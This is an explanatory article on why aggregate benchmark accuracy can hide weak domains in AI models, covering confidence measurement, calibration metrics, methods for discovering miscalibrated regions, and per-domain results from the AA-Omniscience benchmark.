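# Per-domain evaluation of AI reliability versus aggregate benchmark accuracy

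## What benchmark accuracy and model confidence mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Broad benchmarks cover dozens of subjects, and developers usually publish the result as a single percentage. Buyers and users often read that percentage as a measure of how far they can trust the model in their own work. Per-domain evaluation instead judges a model separately in each domain. A domain is a class of questions or tasks that share a subject, a kind of work, a type of user or a setting. Contract law is a domain, and so is triage for members of the public who type in their own symptoms.

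Suppose a language model scores 90% on a broad test. A nurse then asks it for a child's dose of a drug, or a lawyer asks whether a court decision still stands, and the model answers confidently. The 90% measures the model's performance on the test questions. How much anyone can infer from it about this one answer depends on how the evaluator computed the score, what the model's confidence is based on, and whether anyone has compared that confidence with the model's results.

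### From answers to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. For each question, the testing program gives the model the subject's name, up to five solved examples, and the new question followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the program counts the most probable letter as the answer, whether its probability is 30% or 99%.

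Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. When a test covers several subjects, there are two ways to calculate a single score. A pooled score, or aggregate accuracy, is the share of correct answers across all the questions. A domain-averaged score is the average of the accuracies in each subject, with every subject weighted equally. If a model correctly answers 95% of 200 questions in one subject and 70% of 50 questions in another, its pooled score is 225 out of 250, or 90%, while its domain-averaged score is 82.5%.

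Both pooling and domain averaging are used for MMLU. The open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness pools MMLU by default, according to its manual page, *Groups & Benchmarks*. Meta reported a domain average for Llama 3.1 70B. Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists the model's 79.3 as a "macro" score, meaning each subject has equal weight. The choice matters because the subjects differ so much in size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects, including 1,534 in professional law and 91 in college physics. Professional law therefore gets about 12% of the total weight under pooling but less than 2% under domain averaging.

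### Where a confidence figure comes from

In the technical sense, a model's confidence is the probability that its answer is correct. The model may state this probability, or an evaluator may derive it from the model's outputs. An assured tone is not confidence in this sense, although users may well treat it that way. Evaluators get the probability in three ways.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer, which works with any model. These percentages tend to be coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate people's age at death and to state how likely each estimate was to fall within a given range. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and models trained to reason at length before answering did so in 61%.

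An evaluator can also measure confidence by combining the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model writes, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies behind commercial models often withhold the access this requires. The result also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Across five small open models and four question sets, average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Michael and colleagues encountered a further problem when models reason before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its working,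 a high probability for the letter C mostly reflects that sentence.

The last method of measuring confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of samples that agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on 265,000 samples, 50 per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A model can repeat an answer because it has the relevant knowledge, but also because the same misconception or preference for an option position affects every sample.

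### Checking confidence against results

The ten invented answers below are enough to compute every measure the rest of the subject relies on. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
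| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A first check is to subtract accuracy from average confidence, but this can be misleading because errors at different confidence levels can cancel. For example, a model gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which four are right (80%), and five with 50% confidence, of which three are right (60%). Seven of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 70%. Average confidence is also 70%, so the difference is zero, even though the model is overconfident at the first level and underconfident at the second.

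Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps overconfidence and underconfidence from cancelling out. The evaluator sorts the answers into confidence bands, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each. For the table this gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The result depends on how the evaluator chooses the bands, and putting all ten answers into one band reduces the ECE to zero. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bands, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

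The Brier score is the average of the squared differences in the last column, calculated without bands. Here it is 2.10 / 10 = 0.21, and lower is better. A model gets the best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 on average if it states 0.8 and 0.17 if it states 0.9. Answer 5 accounts for more than a third of the total. It is a confident error for a user who acts on anything at 0.9 or above, meaning that the answer is wrong and the user would have acted on it.

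Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer does in 3, and the two tie in 10, AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

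Discrimination makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person or another system. If the model in the table abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.9, it would answer half the questions and get 80% of those right, compared with 70% when it answers them all. The best threshold depends on how harmful errors are in the domain. Evaluators also have to decide how to score an abstention. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is.

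By this measure, none of the three sources of confidence performs best in every study. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared them on 1,500 short factual questions with an open 30-billion-parameter model. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.60 for a token-based method. Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions found only small differences, well within the margin of error. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence (0.70) ranked answers better than token confidence read after a bare question (0.57) but worse than token confidence read after the original prompt (0.76). A confidence figure therefore means little without a description of the method and prompt that produced it.

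### The same confidence for every answer

If the model gives the same ten answers but attaches a confidence of 0.7 to each, all ten fall into one band, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Matta and colleagues show that any model that attaches its overall accuracy, α, to every answer is perfectly calibrated, because only one band contains any answers and the difference in that band is α − α = 0. But in the ten-answer example, all 21 pairs of right and wrong answers are now ties, so AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores don't help a user tell which three answers are wrong.

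The Brier score is again 0.21, so it does not distinguish the two sets of figures. In this example, the gain in calibration exactly offsets the loss in discrimination. A fixed correction to the original figures, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.6, does better. It reduces the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.20, while AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers has not changed.

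The model that scored 90% on a broad test could also attach 90% confidence to every answer. It would then be perfectly calibrated on that test, but its 90% confidence in the child's dose would only repeat the test average. On a different mix of questions, it might not even be calibrated.

Some current models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. These confidence figures are too high, and because they barely vary, they give a user little basis for choosing between answers.

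A model can also be overconfident and still rank problems better than chance by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least an even chance of resolving, and state its probability of success before each attempt. Its average forecast over the 87 problems that remained after an audit was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a success rate of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by forecasting 0.5 every time. Its AUROC, however, was 0.714, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are few, and some of the problems shared a method of proof, so the evidence that the model can rank problems is weaker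 than the evidence that it is overconfident.

### Three claims

People who cite a benchmark score as a reason to use a model tend to treat three claims as one: that the model is usually right, that its confidence matches its accuracy, and that its confident answers are reliable enough to act on in their setting.

Accuracy is relevant to the claim that the model is usually right, but it can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to establish, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Neither measure covers paediatric dosing unless the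 test contains questions like the nurse's.

A model's confidence has to be measured separately from its accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that their eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 82.7% accurate and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, but was only 70.5% accurate. Newer models can be well calibrated on particular tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. The same model was overconfident by about 16 points in the audit of question-answering agents.

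Whether an AI system is fit to act depends on the consequences of its errors as well as their frequency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the practical purpose of confidence is to help a user decide whether to act, verify or defer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that a system that is right 90% of the time may be adequate when a person checks its output and inadequate when it acts alone. It also notes that ordinary accuracy weights an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted production database.

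A model can be fit for a use even if it is inaccurate and poorly calibrated. Khaitan and colleagues' model solved about a tenth of its problems and was wildly overconfident, yet a mathematician could reasonably use its forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, and proof-checking software can reject a faulty proof. The nurse has no such check if the dose goes straight to the patient. Before relying on the model for dosing, a hospital would need to know how often its confident dosing answers are wrong, how much harm those errors could do, and how likely someone is to catch them in time.

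## How an average can hide a weak domain

A hospital cannot tell from a model's overall benchmark score how often its dosing answers are wrong, because very different results in the individual domains can produce the same total. Aggregate accuracy is a weighted sum of the accuracies in each domain:

aggregate accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here aᵢ is the model's accuracy in domain i, and the weight wᵢ is that domain's share of the test questions. To estimate accuracy in a particular use, an evaluator keeps each aᵢ but replaces wᵢ with the domain's share of the deployment distribution, the mix of questions, users and conditions in that use.

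### Who sets the weights

The people who build a benchmark set its weights, often without meaning to. Professional law weighs heavily in MMLU's pooled score because the students who assembled the test collected more than 1,500 law questions, not because anyone had measured how often users ask about law. Weighting each domain equally doesn't reflect actual use any better.

Suppose a test has 900 general medical questions and 100 questions about doses, and a model answers all of them with 90% confidence.

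| Domain | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
| Dosing | 100 | 72 | 72% | 90% | +18 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A model that correctly answers 72% of dosing questions and 92% of other questions scores 90% on a test where 10% of the questions concern dosing (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72%). On a hospital ward where 80% of the questions concern dosing, its overall accuracy would be 76% (0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 72%), even though its accuracy in each domain is the same. This calculation assumes that the ward's dosing questions are about as hard as the ones in the test, which someone would have to check.

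The smaller a domain's weight in the average, the worse the model can do there without anyone noticing. If dosing made up only 2% of the test, a fall in dosing accuracy from 92% to 42% would lower the total by a single point. Accuracy also varies widely within real benchmarks. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which one model scored 54% overall on MATH, a set of competition problems, and between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

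A model could be more or less reliable in use than its benchmark score suggests, depending on which questions users ask. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it to be less reliable. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer, and it has to interpolate across the spans between them, so long spans are less reliable. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each span once reflects the 5-metre average, while users experience the 6.8-metre one.

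The experienced average is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. Here CV is 3/5, so the experienced average is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered pylons, the multiplier is 2. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance the person covers. In Gans's model, this is why benchmark scores can improve while surprising failures persist.

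The argument depends on users' questions being spread evenly across subjects, including those the model knows little about. Gans assumes this but does not measure it. If people mostly ask about well-documented subjects, the benchmark could instead understate accuracy in use.

Benchmarks also differ in how much their scores depend on the mix of questions. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) ran 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped the questions by how similarly a model responded to them. They then removed 5% to 50% of each benchmark's questions, choosing ones that closely resembled others and removing more where performance was uneven across the groups. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which is about biomedical research, and the shift was often statistically significant.

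Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing Harmony alongside accuracy. Harmony gives each group of questions a mass that grows with the group's size and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the benchmark's mean. It scores how evenly that mass is spread, from 0 to 1. Harmony is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace the domain results. If a model answered 92% of one group of 500 questions correctly and 72% of another group of 500, it would get the highest possible Harmony, 1, because the two groups are equally large and equally far from the mean of 82%.

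### Errors that cancel

In the dosing example, the model is underconfident by 2 points on the 900 general questions and overconfident by 18 points on the 100 dosing questions. The two errors cancel exactly, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. Confidence bands can't prevent this, because the general answers and the dosing answers are all in the same band.

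Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate this hidden error, known as grouping loss. It arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The Brier score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible part that remains even if every confidence figure is the true probability. If all questions within a domain are equally hard for the model, the dosing example works out as follows:

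- The calibration loss is 0.
- The grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036.
- The irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.0864.

Grouping loss accounts for only 4% of the total of 0.09, although almost one in five dosing answers would need to change from wrong to right to justify 90% confidence. Grouping loss is an average over all the questions, so a small domain has little effect on it.

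Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same pattern in an early open model, Mistral-7B. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss, a lower bound, was only 0.002 of a total Brier score of 0.114.

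Evaluators may overlook a property that few benchmarks label, such as the number of correct answers a question has. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies this property. For example, a request to name any over-the-counter headache drug has several correct answers. If a model names acetaminophen in some samples and ibuprofen in others, a method that bases confidence on agreement between samples reports low confidence, even though both answers are right.

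On a test of 12,000 factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an accuracy of 48.0% when a question had one correct answer and 61.7% when it had six. Its confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The model was overconfident by about 3 points on the first kind of question and underconfident by about 26 on the second. Splitting the results by subject would not have revealed this, because every subject contained both kinds. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. The confidence the model stated in words was above 92% on both kinds, far above its accuracy.

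### Calibration depends on the questions

Matta and colleagues conclude from cases like these that calibration depends on both the confidence function, which is the rule that assigns a probability to each answer, and the distribution of questions. The model in the dosing example is calibrated on a mix with 10% dosing questions and overconfident by 14 points on a mix with 80%, even though the model and its confidence figures stay the same.

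To prove that a function calibrated on a set of questions can be miscalibrated on part of that set, they select only the questions that the model gets wrong. Accuracy in every confidence band is then zero, so any confidence above zero is too high, and the calibration error is positive.

The proof is valid but has little practical force by itself. Nobody can select the wrong answers before marking them, and even an ideal forecaster who always states the true probability would be miscalibrated if judged only on the days when the forecast turned out wrong. The argument matters for groups that a user can recognise in advance. A nurse knows that a question is about a dose before the model answers it, so the hospital could have found and acted on a calibration error on dosing questions. Matta and colleagues claim only that a calibrated function may be badly miscalibrated when the questions are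 divided by topic, difficulty or domain, so each function has to be measured to find out whether it is.

A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, but someone has to choose the groups first.

### Finding weak regions without labels

A slice is a subset of test cases that an evaluator examines separately. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) explain in *BehaviorBox* that early methods for finding weak slices searched through existing labels, so they could only find weaknesses that those labels described. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search without these labels, using only the questions, the model's confidence in each answer, and whether each answer was right.

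They start from the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. With 90% confidence, a right answer has a residual of +0.1 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.9. The miscalibration field is the expected residual for a given question x:

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

where Y is the outcome and f is the confidence. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence. In the dosing example the field is −0.18 for dosing questions and +0.02 for the others. When a model gives every answer the same confidence, as some current models nearly do, the field is just local accuracy minus a constant, and looking for miscalibrated regions amounts to looking for weak ones.

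One residual provides almost no information about the field, since even a model that is right 90% of the time produces some residuals of −0.9. The method's estimate is therefore a weighted average of the residuals of similar questions. Each similar question gets a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the question being assessed and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

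The difficult part is deciding which questions count as neighbours. Language models convert each question into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and questions with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states. But questions with similar meanings can have different calibration errors, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to rearrange the hidden states so that questions with similar calibration errors end up close together. They train the network to maximize the average *squared* local estimate.

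The dosing example shows how this goal rewards the network for separating domains whose errors cancel when pooled. If every neighbourhood contains dosing and general questions in the same 1:9 proportion as the test, the residuals cancel and each local estimate is about zero. If the network separates the two domains, the average squared estimate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, which equals the grouping loss.

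The network can also inflate the average squared estimate by moving every question far away from all the others, so that each local estimate is just that question's own residual. The average square is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is 25 times the real signal and mostly luck. To prevent this, training includes a penalty whenever the weights around a question add up to less than 20. σ and the strength of the penalty are chosen by checking whether adding the estimated field to the model's confidence improves the Brier score on separate validation questions. During testing, all the neighbours come from the training set, so the test answers cannot influence the estimates.

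Even with a total weight of 20, the standard error of a local estimate could be as high as 0.11 under the paper's variance bound. Individual estimates can therefore be far off, and most of the evidence comes from the results on held-out questions.

### Results on invented and real data

The first test used 10,000 invented data points in three clusters, for which the true field was known. In one cluster, confidence equalled the true probability. In the other two, the true log-odds were one unit lower or higher, so a stated 50% corresponded to a true probability of 27% or 73%. Across all the points, the model looked close to calibrated. The method had no access to the cluster labels, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on the test points. In a second test, the field varied in waves, and the method recovered the field least accurately when the waves were both shallow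 and close together.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets. Three are multiple-choice: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, a large set of medical questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. The researchers compared calibration error on the whole test set with the error in the worse of two slices, one where the estimated field was below −0.05 and one where it was above +0.05.

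In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the error in the worse slice was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. The largest gaps included 0.132 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF and 0.124 for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU. Most of the models had almost no gap on at least one dataset, and in several combinations the model was overconfident by a similar amount across slices. Averaging over the original hidden states found a positive gap in 58% of the combinations, compared with 80% for the learned arrangement of those states.

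It is less clear how much of the test these slices cover. The reported average for the 18 combinations is 41% of the test questions, but the individual slice sizes listed for them range from under 1% to 48% and average about 26%. With either average, the hidden calibration problem would affect a large part of the test.

All twelve were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The study used them because their confidence figures vary more. The method also needs hidden states, which companies generally do not provide for commercial models. The results therefore show that hidden regions exist in small open models, but not how large they are in the assistants most people use.

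### Correcting confidence locally

The usual ways to correct a model's confidence use only the confidence figure, so they give the same correction to any two answers with the same confidence. Temperature scaling makes all the figures more or less extreme with a single setting, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. Neither method would change anything in the dosing example, because the stated confidence of 90% already matches the average accuracy.

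Adding the miscalibration field to the confidence would lower it from 90% to 72% for dosing questions and raise it to 92% for general ones. The Brier score would improve from 0.09 to 0.0864. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 because the two domains would now have different confidence figures. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a slightly more complicated formula that keeps the corrected figures between 0 and 1.

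Across the twelve models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but often worsened it on questions where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident slices without increasing it elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst slice was greatest where the field varied most. The comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the same estimated field both defines the slices and supplies the correction.

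### Gaps in the model and gaps in the benchmark

Bohacek and colleagues look for weak accuracy rather than wrong confidence, and for topics that a benchmark leaves out. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden states as a combination of a few active "concepts" from a dictionary of thousands. Another language model typically gives each concept a short label based on the text that activates it.

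For every benchmark question, the method measures how strongly each concept is active, averaged over the question's tokens. The model's score on a concept is then a weighted average of its results, with the activations as weights:

concept score = Σ (result × activation) / Σ activation

If a concept has an activation of 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, its score is 0.2. This is again a weighted average, except that a question can belong to many concepts to different degrees. A benchmark's coverage of a concept is the concept's total activation divided by the average total for all concepts, so a value of 1 means average coverage.

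They applied the method to five open models. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, they found very uneven coverage. English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks, including one labelled "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". SWE-Bench, a separate test of programming ability, had little on compilers or computer security. The model scored worst on concepts such as politely refusing a request, formatting historical dates and checking for palindromes. Some of these were known weaknesses of language models, which is modest evidence that the method works.

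The scores were stable across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The standard deviation for model scores was 0.014. An autoencoder built for a different model produced similar themes, but the individual concepts did not match one to one.

| | Miscalibration field | Competency gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Outcome minus confidence | Accuracy and coverage by concept |
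| Needs | Marked answers, confidence, hidden states | Marked answers and a sparse autoencoder |
| Produces | Regions without names | Concepts with machine-written labels |
| Can show overconfidence | Yes | No |
| Can show missing topics | No | Yes, if the concept is in the dictionary |

A hospital could use the first method to check whether the model is overconfident on the benchmark's dosing questions, and the second to check whether the benchmark covers paediatric doses at all.

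### Where discovery fails

Any search through enough slices will find some that look bad by chance. To measure this effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, which destroys any real pattern, and reran the whole method. They did this 20 times for each of six combinations of model and dataset. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six, and in three of them the shuffled gap was practically zero. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, shuffled data still produced an average gap of 0.063, about half of the real one. That is above 0.06, their threshold for a substantial gap, so a gap of that size is weak evidence unless someone has run the same check.

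Small slices need particular care. For Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, one of the largest gaps in the study, 0.110, was in a slice with 0.7% of the test questions, or about eight of roughly 1,200. Repeated runs with different random starting points also gave conflicting results about whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on 9% to 21% of questions, depending on the combination.

Methods that divide the questions into a fixed number of groups require developers to choose that number. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a paper on a slice-finding method, notes that developers often choose it by rule of thumb, because the proper quality measures require the true slices, which nobody has in practice. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that their groups may change with the clustering method and the number of clusters.

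A real slice may still be hard to describe. On MMLU-Pro, the original hidden states of Qwen3-8B grouped questions partly by subject, but the regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found each contained several subjects. A hospital can't turn such a region into a rule telling nurses which questions to avoid, although software can apply a correction to it.

Labels make a slice easier to discuss but can mislead. One of the weak concepts that Bohacek and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B was labelled as image contrast adjustment, although the model cannot process images. The text behind it consisted of Photoshop scripts, tutorials and image metadata. A low score may also mean only that a concept tends to occur in hard questions, because the method does not correct for question difficulty.

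People can check whether the errors in a suspected slice have something in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that work by having an algorithm choose which examples to show an annotator. In a task of recognising toxic comments, 2–10% of the available labels were enough for competitive accuracy on several slices. People had defined those slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a known category from few labels, but recognising a category that nobody has thought of is harder.

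No method can measure a model's performance on questions that are not in the data. *GH-ESD* (2025), a study of slice discovery for image recognition, notes that statistical analysis may miss a type of failure that is rare in the test set. If the test has no dosing questions, dosing has zero weight in the total, and a score of 90% is compatible with any dosing accuracy from 0% to 100%. The concept dictionary can sometimes reveal that a topic is missing, if the model represents it internally, but it cannot show how well the model would do on that topic. Measuring that requires someone to write the questions and mark the answers.

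## How much confidence and accuracy vary between domains

In the invented hospital example, the model was 20 points less accurate on dosing questions than on other medical questions. Real models also do better in some subjects than in others, but the size of the gap depends on what an evaluator measures and how many wrong answers the measurement includes. Most of the figures below come from two projects. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in six professional domains. The Metacognitive Profile Atlas, a dataset covering 33 models, shows how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in six groups of subjects.

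### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

If a benchmark counts only right answers, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

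An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. The system then rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. For example, it changed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard for them, so the scores are probably lower than the same models would get on everyday questions in the same fields.

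The model has no search tool or documents. The testers tell it the topic, ask for just the answer, and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model gives each response one of four grades. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and if the model replies that it isn't certain, the response is graded as not attempted.

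If c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or abstains from every question. A model that always abstained would have come fourth among the 36 models in the first results. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

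The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not fully correct. It is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets eight wrong and abstains on two, its hallucination rate is 80%, although only 8% of its responses are wrong.

### Results from November 2025

The table shows four of the models in the first results. The shares of wrong answers are derived from the published figures, as are the index values for every model except Claude 4.1 Opus.

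| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many right answers as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index because it abstained much more often. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero on the index.

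Three models each led in different domains. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' article announcing the benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model by its results in their own domain.

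That advice is sensible, but the named leaders are weaker evidence than they appear. All three models had overall scores between 0 and 4.8. If the six domains were equally large, each would have 1,000 questions, and the index for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus would have a margin of error of about 5 points in each domain. A different set of health questions could therefore have produced a different leader in health. Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with some of the models and found almost no change in the index. This rules out randomness in the models' answers as an important source of error, but not luck in the choice of questions.

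The domain chart is also of limited use because Artificial Analysis colours each domain separately, from red for the lowest score of any model to green for the highest. The colours show which models do relatively well in law, which helps a law firm choose between them. They don't show whether any one model is more reliable in law than in health, and a hospital needs that kind of comparison to decide which questions to send to a model it already has.

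### Current results

The best index on the original questions rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 40 in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44.

In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that were already public, added new ones, and corrected others. It also changed the grading model. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

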